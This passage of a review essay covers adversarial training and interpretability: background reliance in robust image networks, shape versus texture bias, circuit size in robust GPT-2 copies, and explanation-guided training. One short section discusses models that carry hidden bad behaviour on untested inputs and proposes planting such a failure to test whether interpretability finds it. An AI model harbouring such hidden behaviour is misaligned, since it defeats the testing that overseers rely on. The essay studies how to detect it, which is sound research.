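The attack changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which can be at most ε times the dual norm of the weights, ‖θ‖_q. The attacker chooses the direction that makes the existing error worse, so every error grows by this amount. If the features and the noise follow bell curves, the loss simplifies to

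$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80,\quad c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36,$$

where σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack. Training can therefore accept a larger ordinary error in exchange for weights with a smaller dual norm.

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, which always have the same value in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same predictions, so the ordinary training loss is the same for every such pair, but their penalties under attack differ. In the last row of the table, the spurious feature is three times larger, so a weight of 1/3 on it is enough to give the same predictions.

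| Weight on core, spurious | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00 ε | 1.00 ε | 1.00 ε |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 ε | 0.71 ε | 1.00 ε |
| 0, 1/3 (spurious feature three times larger) | 0.33 ε | 0.33 ε | 0.33 ε |

When all the weight is on the core feature, an ℓ2 attacker can move that feature by the full ε, for a total effect of ε. If the weight is split evenly between the core and spurious features, the attacker does best by moving each by 0.71ε. Each movement counts only half, so the total effect is 0.71ε. Spreading the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can move both features by the full ε. But a larger feature needs a smaller weight, so moving it does less harm. Under ℓ∞, training therefore favours the spurious feature only if it is larger than the core feature.

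Weighting the core and spurious features equally causes errors when the correlation between them breaks, as with the earlier classifier that told cows from camels by the ground. If the two features have opposite signs, they cancel and the model predicts zero every time.

In practice the correlation is imperfect, so relying on a spurious feature also increases ordinary error. Moayeri and colleagues simulated this with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the model put more weight on the spurious features as the attack budget grew. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only after they made the spurious features larger. They acknowledge that the theory assumes core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for an object and its background, but not for an object and its colour.

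### Twenty robust networks on five benchmarks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same sizes. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with a separate network of each size for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

Two of the five benchmarks add random noise to one part of a picture at a time. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues introduced the first of these, RIVAL10, which has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with the objects outlined by hand. If a network's accuracy is a_bg with noise on the background and a_fg with noise on the object, its relative foreground sensitivity is

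$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{bg}+a_{fg}}{2}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a low score means the network is relatively sensitive to the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy. A network with accuracies of 80% and 60% scores 0.33, while one with 95% and 85% scores 0.5 despite its smaller gap. Without this correction, a network that resisted noise everywhere would seem to rely on the background more than it does.

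Salient ImageNet-1M, the dataset that Singla and colleagues built, uses the same formula for core and non-core regions across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and calls the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). The other three benchmarks change the surroundings themselves:

| Benchmark | What changes | Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks | Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Noise on object or background | RFS fell as the budget grew | RFS also fell |
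| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or other regions | RCS fell as the budget grew | RCS did not fall consistently |
| ImageNet-9 | Background from the same class or a random one | Larger accuracy gap in 9 of 10 | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Land and water birds on usual or swapped backgrounds | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual places and positions | Larger loss of accuracy than expected | Larger loss than expected |

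Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could produce some of these results by itself. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, against 75.8% for the ordinary network. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet, which changes the objects' surroundings, by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for robust networks than for ordinary ones, so they lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. The ratio was about the same for both kinds of network on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to the whole picture.

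On ImageNet-9, when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds from the same class, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy and the one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%. Lower accuracy does not explain the difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks, because each ℓ2 network had roughly the same ordinary accuracy as its ℓ∞ counterpart.

ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds provide the clearest evidence because they change the background without changing the object. ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which could hurt a network that relies on their shape. The noise tests measure how easily noise disrupts a network, which may differ from how much the network uses the original image content. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues had to train a new final layer for the bird task, so the results describe what a simple classifier picks up from the networks' features rather than how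 the original networks classify.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same general pattern in a wider ResNet and five other architectures. They suggest that ℓ∞ training had less effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because telling 1,000 classes apart makes the spurious features smaller. With so many classes, a small change to a background may be enough to associate it with another class. This explanation fits their theory, but they did not measure the features' size.

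Ordinary networks also depend heavily on backgrounds, so adversarial training worsens an existing problem. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) moved ImageNet objects onto other backgrounds and varied the objects' size. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 65.9% on the original background and 46.6% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, the scores were 38.6% and 8.7%. They reported no comparison with robust networks.

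#### A spurious feature that improves robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the connection in reverse. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were usually reddish and the other five usually greenish, then trained networks in the ordinary way. When the test pictures had the same tints, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack. The gain was up to four times as large as on unattacked pictures.

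The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget could not remove it. Networks that use the tint would therefore score better on a robustness benchmark whose test pictures share the training set's correlations.

### More shape and more background

These results seem to conflict with evidence that robust networks rely on the shapes of objects. That evidence builds on *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a picture had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people saw a cat, but ordinary networks classified it as an elephant.

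Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training reduces this preference for texture. They distorted test pictures that each network had classified correctly and measured what share it still got right. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary network got 7.3% right when the pictures were repainted in the style of random paintings, while networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 18% to 21% right. A deliberately undertrained ordinary network got 7.2% right, so the improvement did not come from lower accuracy. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, the difference was smaller (16.8% against 20% to 22%).

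Removing fine detail from the Caltech-256 pictures had a much larger effect. The ordinary network kept 15.8% of its correct answers and the robust one kept 71.1%. When only the fine detail remained, the ordinary network kept 16.5% and the robust one 3.6%. Robust networks also tended to lose more accuracy than ordinary ones when Zhang and Zhu cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them, which destroys large shapes but preserves most textures.

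*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the test with conflicting shapes and textures on three ImageNet architectures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 67% matched the shape for robust networks and 25% for ordinary ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that such a percentage can rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures. That can't fully explain this result, because the robust networks also matched the shape on more pictures. Each of the six networks matched the shape or the texture on between 669 and 877 pictures, so each ordinary network matched the shape on at most about 230 and each robust one on at least about 440. Kim, Lee and colleagues also criticise the pictures, because people often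 cannot recognise the shape or the texture in them.

The original claim about texture may also need revising. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed textures away, but only 28% when they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shapes, such as the parts of an object. If so, Zhang and Zhu's results may be better described as a move from fine, local patterns to large, smooth ones than as one from texture to shape.

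That description would also reconcile the two sets of findings. Shape and texture are kinds of pattern, and either can occur in the object or in the background. A shoreline or a wide area of blue water is as large and smooth as a ship's outline, and small perturbations can't remove any of them. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that networks use water and coasts to classify ships, and twigs and branches to classify birds.

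Adversarial training may therefore increase the use of large patterns both on the object and in the background. If much of the evidence on the object is fine detail, such as fur or feathers, and much of the evidence in the background is coarse, the model will rely relatively more on the background. These studies did not test that explanation directly. But Chen and colleagues and Moayeri and colleagues both tested ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3, so the same kind of robust network can score higher on shape and also depend more on the background.

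Chen and colleagues also found that the units inside robust networks more often detected simple features, such as colours and textures, and less often whole objects. A network can therefore rely more on shape to classify images without having many units that respond to the shapes of particular objects.

### When adversarial perturbations reduce background reliance

The mixed results for ℓ∞ training suggest that greater reliance on the background is not inevitable. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) investigated when it occurs. Their data has one core feature and one spurious feature. They vary how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label and how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart the two classes lie on that feature relative to their spread.

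Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier on unaltered data, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. They tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. If the spurious feature was the more separable one and had correlated strongly with the label in training, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could make the second classifier perform worse than the first.

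In other conditions, ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier better. This happened for a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and also when the correlation was strong but the core feature was more separable. The two-feature example above gives a similar result. If the core feature is three times larger than the spurious one, the penalty under an ℓ∞ attack is 0.33ε for relying on the core feature alone and ε for relying on the spurious feature alone.

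This might explain why about half of the ℓ∞ networks did no worse than ordinary ones on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. In a few cases ℓ∞ training even seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which Moayeri and colleagues said their theory could not explain. Wang and colleagues found similar results with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data. They note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can yet use their conditions to predict what adversarial training will do on ImageNet.

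Another experiment suggests that the type of perturbation matters as well as its size. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained networks on perturbed pictures with wrong labels, much as the MIT group had done. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations relied heavily on the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Others were trained on plausible counterfactuals, which alter a picture into a believable example of another class. These networks relied on the backgrounds less and did better than ordinarily trained ones. The experiment did not use adversarial training, but it suggests that the faint patterns in perturbations can also come from backgrounds. If so, removing non-robust features would not separate the object from its surroundings.

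### Finding the wrong reason

An explanation can be useful because it reveals a bad reason for a network's prediction. If people can see that a network recognises skis partly by the mountains behind them, they can expect that it may fail on skis in a garage.

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Singla and colleagues took the five units in a robust network's last internal layer that best predicted the class. They showed workers the five pictures that activated each unit most, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the pictures altered to activate the unit more strongly. Five workers judged whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 630 of the 5,000 units spurious for their class. At least one unit was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 of them.

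In a further check with a larger set of pictures, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing for 95% of the units. The figure was lower for spurious units (87%) than for core ones (96%), so people may find background features somewhat harder to identify. The study did not repeat the procedure with an ordinary network, so it does not show how much the robust training helped.

A map can also fail to reveal the problem. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared outlines of the objects in RIVAL10 with maps from GradCAM, which marks the broad regions that contribute to an answer. On average, the maps overlapped the objects about equally well for all types of network, even though robust ResNets had much lower foreground sensitivity than ordinary ones. The researchers found this difference by altering the backgrounds.

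People can use the spurious regions they have identified to change how a model is trained. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by adding noise outside the core regions in some batches and penalizing the gradient there. This raised accuracy on test pictures with noise outside the core regions from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 75%.

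## Are robust models easier to reverse-engineer?

Recognising what a network responds to falls far short of reconstructing how it reaches an answer. Reconstruction is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A network's computation might be easier to trace if adversarial training leaves it with fewer or less tangled features. But the SAE results on toy models and ResNet-18 concern only how features are stored, and people's predictions of single units don't show how the units work together. The most direct evidence comes from a small language model.

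### Circuits and faithfulness

GPT-2 Small is a language model with 124 million parameters that predicts the next word of a text. Each of its twelve layers has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one block that transforms the information at each position. Researchers can represent the model as a graph of 156 components with 32,491 connections. A circuit is a part of this graph that still performs a task when the rest is disabled.

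In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit for completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". One can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other. The circuit has 26 attention heads that carry out roughly these steps. Some detect the repeated name, others make later heads attend to it less, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled this final group, backup heads took over the copying. A circuit that performs a task well can therefore still omit parts that the model can use for that task.

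Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test a circuit by running the model on a normal prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries the activity from an altered prompt. They then measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer. For the name task, this is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. The circuit's faithfulness is

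$$F=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

where m is the preference with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's preference on the normal prompt, and b′ is its preference on the altered one. Suppose the altered prompt swaps the two names, and the full model's preference changes from 4 to −4. A circuit with a preference of 2.8 then has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/8 = 85%. At 50%, it would have no preference for either name. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach at least 85% with only 1–2% of the connections.

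### Matching an ordinary and a robust GPT-2

After the toy experiment on fragile features, Elimadi asked whether reducing superposition would make real models easier to interpret. The follow-up, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compares seven copies of GPT-2 Small. Elimadi trained them all further on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, in the same order. One copy received ordinary training. The other six also trained against attacks on their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. A ten-round PGD attack could move each embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the copy.

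"Robust" here means only that the model's predictions are less sensitive to small changes in its embeddings. An attacker couldn't make these changes by typing, because a slightly shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word.

Elimadi started from the published model because a model trained from scratch did not learn the ability under study. It chose the right name only 55.4% of the time. Another early attempt trained the model against a one-step attack. Its loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-round attack, the same failure that Mądry and colleagues had seen in image networks.

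All seven copies in the final comparison chose the right name at least 99.4% of the time, so they all still had the ability whose circuit Elimadi wanted to measure. The main comparison is between the ordinary copy, whose loss rose by 1.642 under the ten-round attack, and the most robust copy, whose loss rose by 0.362.

### Fewer active features

Elimadi first trained SAEs on the activity at one layer of each model. Each SAE had 12,288 entries, with an average of 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, a small gap but a consistent one across three SAEs trained on each model from different random starting points. Since SAEs may miss the features a model uses, Elimadi also measured how quickly the variance of the activity falls from its strongest directions to its weaker ones. It fell faster in all six robust copies, so the result does not depend only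 on SAEs.

Elimadi next counted the SAE entries that were active at the names and the final word of the prompts, and found 1,612 in the ordinary model and 1,196 in the robust one, a reduction of 26%. Accounting for 90% of the entries' estimated influence on the answer took 343 entries in the ordinary model (21% of the active entries) and 276 in the robust one (23%). The robust model therefore had fewer entries to inspect, but the influence was no more concentrated among them.

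Neither measurement shows how the model combines its features. A model could represent a sentence with a few clean features and still pass them through hundreds of interacting heads. Circuit size is more informative because it counts the connections someone would have to explain to account for the answer. But a list of connections doesn't explain what the heads do, and Wang and colleagues needed many further experiments to work out the role of each group of heads.

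### Circuit size depends on the required faithfulness

Disabling each of the 32,491 connections in turn would be slow, so Elimadi used a faster method from Hanna and colleagues, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\nabla_v L_k$$

Here z_u and z′_u are component u's outputs on the normal and altered prompts, and ∇ᵥL_k measures how the loss responds to a change in v's input. The method computes this gradient at five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. Elimadi scored the connections on 200 prompts, kept the k with the largest absolute scores, and increased k in steps that roughly doubled. The table shows the smallest k tested that reached each level of faithfulness. The last two columns come from a second pair of models, trained on FineWeb,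 a different collection of web text.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary | Robust | Ordinary, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the ordinary model needs fewer connections at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model needs far fewer above that. So tidier activity did not come with a smaller circuit at every level. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% reverses on FineWeb, so it is probably not a general effect. The ties are approximate, because a count of 1,000 can stand for any number from 513 to 1,000.

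The advantage at high faithfulness is more consistent. Four of the six robust copies passed a check that they were not just resisting a weak attack. All four reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 connections and 95% with 2,000. But Elimadi compared them all with the same ordinary copy, so an unusual result for that copy would affect every comparison. Only the FineWeb pair has a separate ordinary model, and its gap at 95% is fourfold instead of eightfold.

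The full scores for the main pair make the difference look less dramatic:

| Connections kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 connections, the models' faithfulness scores differ by only four points. The ordinary model's score then rises so slowly that it needs many more connections to make up a small difference. The robust model's score also falls from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 connections to 4,000. This can happen because some connections work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, found heads that lower the right name's score. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the ordinary one 16,000.

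A circuit of 16,000 connections is about half the model, so it hardly simplifies anything. The robust model's 2,000 connections are about 6% of the graph, which is a real improvement but still a lot for a person to explain. Training a model directly for interpretability may work better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over several simple tasks, in models trained to have few nonzero weights. The comparison is only rough because the tasks and circuit-finding method were different.

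### A smaller circuit, or one that is easier to find?

The search method had performed poorly on this task before. When Hanna and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small with the same measure of preference, faithfulness levelled off at about 60%, while circuits chosen by actually altering each connection quickly passed 80%. The ordinary model's circuit may therefore have 16,000 connections partly because the method ranked connections badly, and a better search might find a much smaller circuit in the same model.

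Adversarial training could make the ranking more accurate without changing the circuit. The by-product view of readable gradients raises a similar worry about saliency maps. The ranking method estimates the effect of a large change from gradients at a few points, which works best when the model responds smoothly. Training against attacks on the embeddings encourages that smoothness, at least for small changes. Swapping a name probably changes the embeddings much more than the attacks did, so the effect may be weak. Ranking the connections in both models by actual interventions would help test this explanation. Elimadi tried a second gradient-based method, but it performed worse on both models, possibly because of an implementation error.

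Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87%. When they disabled individual connections instead of whole components, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average but differ from it on many sentences. Elimadi treated both models the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but disabling connections differently could change the gap.

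In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the circuit a search finds also depends on the choice of prompts. They repeatedly resampled the prompts and searched again with the same family of methods. Across three language models and three tasks, two circuits found for the same model and task shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit's size might be more stable than its exact set of connections. But Elimadi used one fixed set of prompts and one search per model, so nobody knows how much the sizes would vary.

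### The cost on another task

Elimadi also tested whether the models could continue a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The score is the probability the model assigns to valid endings minus the probability it assigns to invalid ones. It fell steadily as robustness increased across the seven copies, from 0.671 for the ordinary copy to 0.442 for the most robust one.

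The robust model again had fewer active SAE entries (360 against 563) and reached 95% faithfulness with fewer connections (2,000 against 8,000). But it was also worse at the task, so its computation may have been simpler because it did less. Elimadi therefore does not count this as evidence for the main result. The same explanation might apply to the name task despite the matched accuracy, because a modest loss of ability may not show up when scores are nearly perfect.

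### Where robust training changes a model

Other recent studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained an image model on corruptions such as blurring and sharpening. The model's attention changed, but its sparse features did not change fundamentally, and its robustness gains did not extend to corruptions absent from training. These corruptions are much less demanding than perturbations chosen to fool the model, so the result is weak evidence about PGD training.

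*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and adversarially trained versions of it. Replacing parts of the ordinary model with their robust counterparts showed that most of the robustness came from the embedding layer and the first attention block. If GPT-2 works similarly, adversarial training might change its later computation little, so there would be less reason to expect simpler circuits there.

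Where the attack is applied can also matter. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that training Llama 2 7B, a larger language model, against perturbations of its internal activity concentrated its representation of refusal in fewer directions, while training against perturbed embeddings left the representation close to the original. Elimadi's attacks also perturbed embeddings, so attacks on internal activity might change circuits more.

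### Attacks and interpretability as tools for one job

Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that robustness and interpretability are two aspects of the same property. A related argument in AI safety is that both fields can help find hidden bad behaviour. A model may behave badly only on inputs that testers never try, yet still contain the mechanism for that behaviour. An attacker looks for the inputs, while an interpretability researcher looks for the mechanism. Each field can also help check the other's findings. If someone uses their understanding of a circuit to design an attack that succeeds, that understanding is probably right. People can also learn something about how the model works from an attack they can describe in words.

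The argument also holds that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret. Elimadi's results add some support for this claim by extending it from pictures and gradients to tracing a computation, though only for one small model and one matched task. They don't test the rest of the argument, because the name task contains no hidden failure and Elimadi did not use the circuits to predict a mistake or design an attack. The argument doesn't depend on smaller circuits either, since attacks and interpretability could serve the same purpose even if robust models were no simpler inside.

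A more relevant experiment would plant the same hidden failure in an ordinary model and a robust one and compare how often researchers find it by studying each model's circuits. The outcome is hard to predict, because Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

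## Does making a model explainable make it robust?

If robustness and explainability were the same property, training a model to be more explainable should also make it more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) suggested early on, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, that interpretable models might be hard to attack. Since then, several teams have trained networks to have readable gradients or stable explanations and then attacked them. The networks usually became harder to fool, but other effects of the training could explain much of the improvement.

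### The size and direction of the gradient

By Etmann and colleagues' linear approximation, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a network's answer from class y to class j has a size of about

$$\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

where f_y and f_j are the scores for the two classes. Training can increase this distance by making the gradient smaller, as long as the gap between the scores shrinks by less. It can also turn the gradient. Suppose two pictures from different classes are 10 apart, and a linear classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between them. If the gradient points straight from one picture to the other, each picture is 5 from the boundary. If the gradient is 87 degrees away from that line, each picture is only 0.26 from the boundary, however long or short the gradient is.

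A gradient that points towards pictures of another class will often look recognizable, so readability and robustness could rise together because of the gradient's direction. A small gradient is not necessarily readable. To show that readability makes a network robust, an experiment therefore has to rule out the effect of gradient size.

Ross and Doshi-Velez could not do this in their experiment, because they penalised the size of the input gradient directly. They added λ‖∇ₓL‖² to the ordinary loss L and trained networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. These networks resisted perturbations made to fool other networks, and when the perturbations could be large, they generally did better than networks trained against a one-step attack. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, the kind normally used to measure robust accuracy.

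Eleven people then labelled attacked pictures without knowing the original labels. On digits, they chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the pictures made with a penalised network and 2.0% of those made with an ordinary one. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez also judged by eye that the penalised networks' gradients were smoother. The penalty on gradient size seems to have produced this readability, much as the by-product view would predict.

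### Training a network to match an explanation

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two effects. They gave the network a target map m for each training picture and used the loss

$$L-\lambda_d\cos(g,m)+\lambda_m\|g\|$$

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the map, and the third penalises its size.

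The best target maps came from an adversarially trained network. Some were plain gradients, and others were smoothed by averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture. As controls, the researchers used maps from an ordinary network, maps with their pixels shuffled, and a penalty on gradient size with no map. They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 40 rounds of PGD:

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked, ℓ2, 80/255 | Attacked, ℓ∞, 8/255 |
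|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 2.51% |
| Smoothed maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 1.84% |
| Smoothed maps from a robust network, shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| Plain maps from a robust network | 85.39% | 62.45% | 8.20% |
| Smoothed maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training (the source of the robust maps) | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |

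Under the ℓ2 attack, the size penalty alone accounts for 47 of the 52 points gained with the best maps. Under the ℓ∞ attack, it achieves almost nothing, and most of the gain comes from the maps' content. An experiment on MNIST also supports the conclusion that gradient size can't be the whole explanation. When Noack and colleagues shuffled a larger share of each map's pixels, robust accuracy fell even though the gradients became smaller.

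It is less clear that readability explains the rest of the improvement. Maps from an ordinary network worked no better than shuffled ones, even after smoothing. The useful maps all came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied some of that network's robustness along with its maps. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing improved the results further, and that on MNIST the new network sometimes surpassed its source. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.25, the new network scored 41.22% and the source network 32.07%, although the source had trained only against ℓ2 attacks. But a smoothed map also contains information about how the robust network behaves around each picture, which could help for reasons unrelated to readability. The researchers did not ask people to judge the maps.

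### Readable gradients without a robust teacher

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided the problem of copying by using neither attacked pictures nor a robust network. For every training picture x and every class, they chose a direction of change that should make x look more like that class, and trained the network to align its gradient with that direction.

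Their simplest method took one arbitrary training picture r from each class and used the direction r − x. Another used the average picture of the class. The most elaborate used a diffusion model to estimate the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which also appears in Srinivas and colleagues' theory. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked, ℓ2, 0.5 | Attacked, ℓ∞, 8/255 |
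|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Directions from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

This is the best evidence that explainability, in the sense of readable gradients, can make a model robust. Giving the gradient term more weight made the attacked pictures more recognisable and the network more robust. On a vision transformer, the diffusion directions gave 61.02% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, against 42.99% for ℓ2 adversarial training, which works poorly on transformers trained from scratch on small datasets. Adding the gradient term to adversarial training also helped a little.

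Ganz and colleagues point out that their loss depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. The trained networks could still have ended up with smaller gradients, and comparing robust accuracies cannot rule this out.

The result for one picture per class also raises doubts about how much the meaning of the directions matters. The difference between two photographs mixes both, backgrounds included, and hardly explains why something is a horse. Yet it gave most of the ℓ2 robustness. The geometric argument predicts this, because the direction points straight at a member of the other class. The diffusion directions concentrate more on the object and gave another 9 points under the ℓ2 attack and 10 under the ℓ∞ attack, so more meaningful directions may well help too. A useful control would give each class a meaningless pattern as its target.

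### Keeping explanations stable

An attack can change a saliency map without changing the answer. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, asked the opposite question: can an attack change the answer without changing the map? They considered maps I(x, c) whose values add up to the score for class c, and proved that any perturbation that changes the answer from y to y′, giving a new picture x′, must satisfy

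$$\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\;\ge\;f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x).$$

Suppose the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 7 and 3. To make "dog" win, an attacker has to close a gap of 4 by lowering the "cat" score, raising the "dog" score, or both. Since each map adds up to its score, the two maps together must change by at least 4. If training prevents them from changing that much, the attack fails.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore trained networks by searching for perturbations within the budget that changed the maps, then penalising the change. Against 200 steps of PGD at 0.3 on MNIST, one version scored 79.0%, while an ordinary network scored 0% and an adversarially trained one 89.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 27.0%, against 17.0% for adversarial training. The tests used only 200 images per dataset, and the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was evidently weak, since Mądry and colleagues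 had reached 45.8% at the same budget, though against a shorter attack.

In a control experiment, the researchers stabilised only the map for the correct class, and accuracy fell to 12.5% on MNIST and 6.5% on CIFAR-10. Stabilising that map alone is therefore not enough to make a network robust, even though it is the only map a user would normally see when asking why the network answered "cat".

The proof also does not require the maps to be readable. A map that put the entire score on one corner pixel would satisfy its conditions, and keeping two such maps stable would stabilize the scores just as well. The method is close to adversarial training with a different loss, and its success is weak evidence about whether people can understand the network.

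### Explanation-guided training in 2026

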